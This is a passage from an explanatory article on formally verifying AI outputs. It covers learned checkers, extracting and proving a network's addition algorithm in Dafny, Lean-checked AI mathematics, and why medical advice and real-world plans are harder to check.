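Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider the stronger goal of rejecting every faulty solution to most problems. They show that a checker can learn to do this if each problem has only a few acceptable solutions and the training data include all of them. The checker can then treat everything else as wrong. This guarantee covers every chain of reasoning but still averages over problems. The condition is also hard to meet, since people can usually write a correct argument in many ways.

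### Turning a network into a program

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes using machine learning to discover an algorithm, then extracting it from the network and verifying it as ordinary code. He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. An automated method converted the network's algorithm into a Python program. They used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

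This guarantee covers every input, but it applies only to the program, not the network. If the two differ somewhere, only the program is safe to use. The extraction method doesn't need verification, because Dafny would reject a faulty program.

Addition is unusually convenient because its specification fits on one line. Tegmark expects that most parameters in a large language model store facts, and that people could separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms worth verifying. Separating them would shorten proofs, but it wouldn't show that the facts are true. A verified program for looking up drug doses still returns a wrong dose if its database contains one.

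### Why mathematics is the easy case

Checking each output has succeeded most clearly in AI-written mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

For the results with Lean proofs, readers don't need to trust the model or know how it found the argument. A proof checker can be very small, and Tegmark mentions one for the formal language Metamath that takes 350 lines of Python. The model can fail thousands of times, because failed proofs only use up computing time. The checker doesn't need a world model, because a proof's validity depends only on the axioms and the rules.

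Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, because conventions such as x/0 = 0 can give a Lean theorem an unexpected meaning. AI could help translate informal statements into formal ones, but there is no automatic check that the translation is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest counting a translation as correct if the formal statement has a proof and, like the informal one, is useful for proving other results. Passing this test is good evidence, but a mistranslation could still pass.

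### Medical advice and plans

Medical advice has no accepted formal specification that a checker could test. Dalrymple and colleagues specify "precise diagnosis and effective treatment" for their diagnostic system but do not define that goal. A formal specification would need a model of the human body and enough data about the patient.

Doctors can still write down parts of what they want. A checker could reject any prescription that exceeds a maximum dose or includes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The checker would cover every output, and building it wouldn't require understanding the learner. But it would accept a safe dose of a useless drug, and it would miss an allergy nobody had recorded.

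A clinical trial can show that a system's advice helps patients on average. That may be a good reason to use the system, but like a PAC bound, this evidence allows for exceptions, and the next patient may be one of them.

A plan of action also raises the problem that people can't always try again. The model can write another proof if one fails in Lean, but if a plan to shut down part of a power grid passes a faulty check, the blackout has already happened by the time anyone finds the fault. The checker therefore needs a world model to predict the plan's effects before anyone carries it out. The rule for the water tank can check every action in advance because its world model contains only one water level and three limits. A comparable check on a plan to reorganize a hospital would need limits on how patients, staff and suppliers might respond, but nobody knows how to write limits that are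 both reliable and narrow enough to approve any useful plan.
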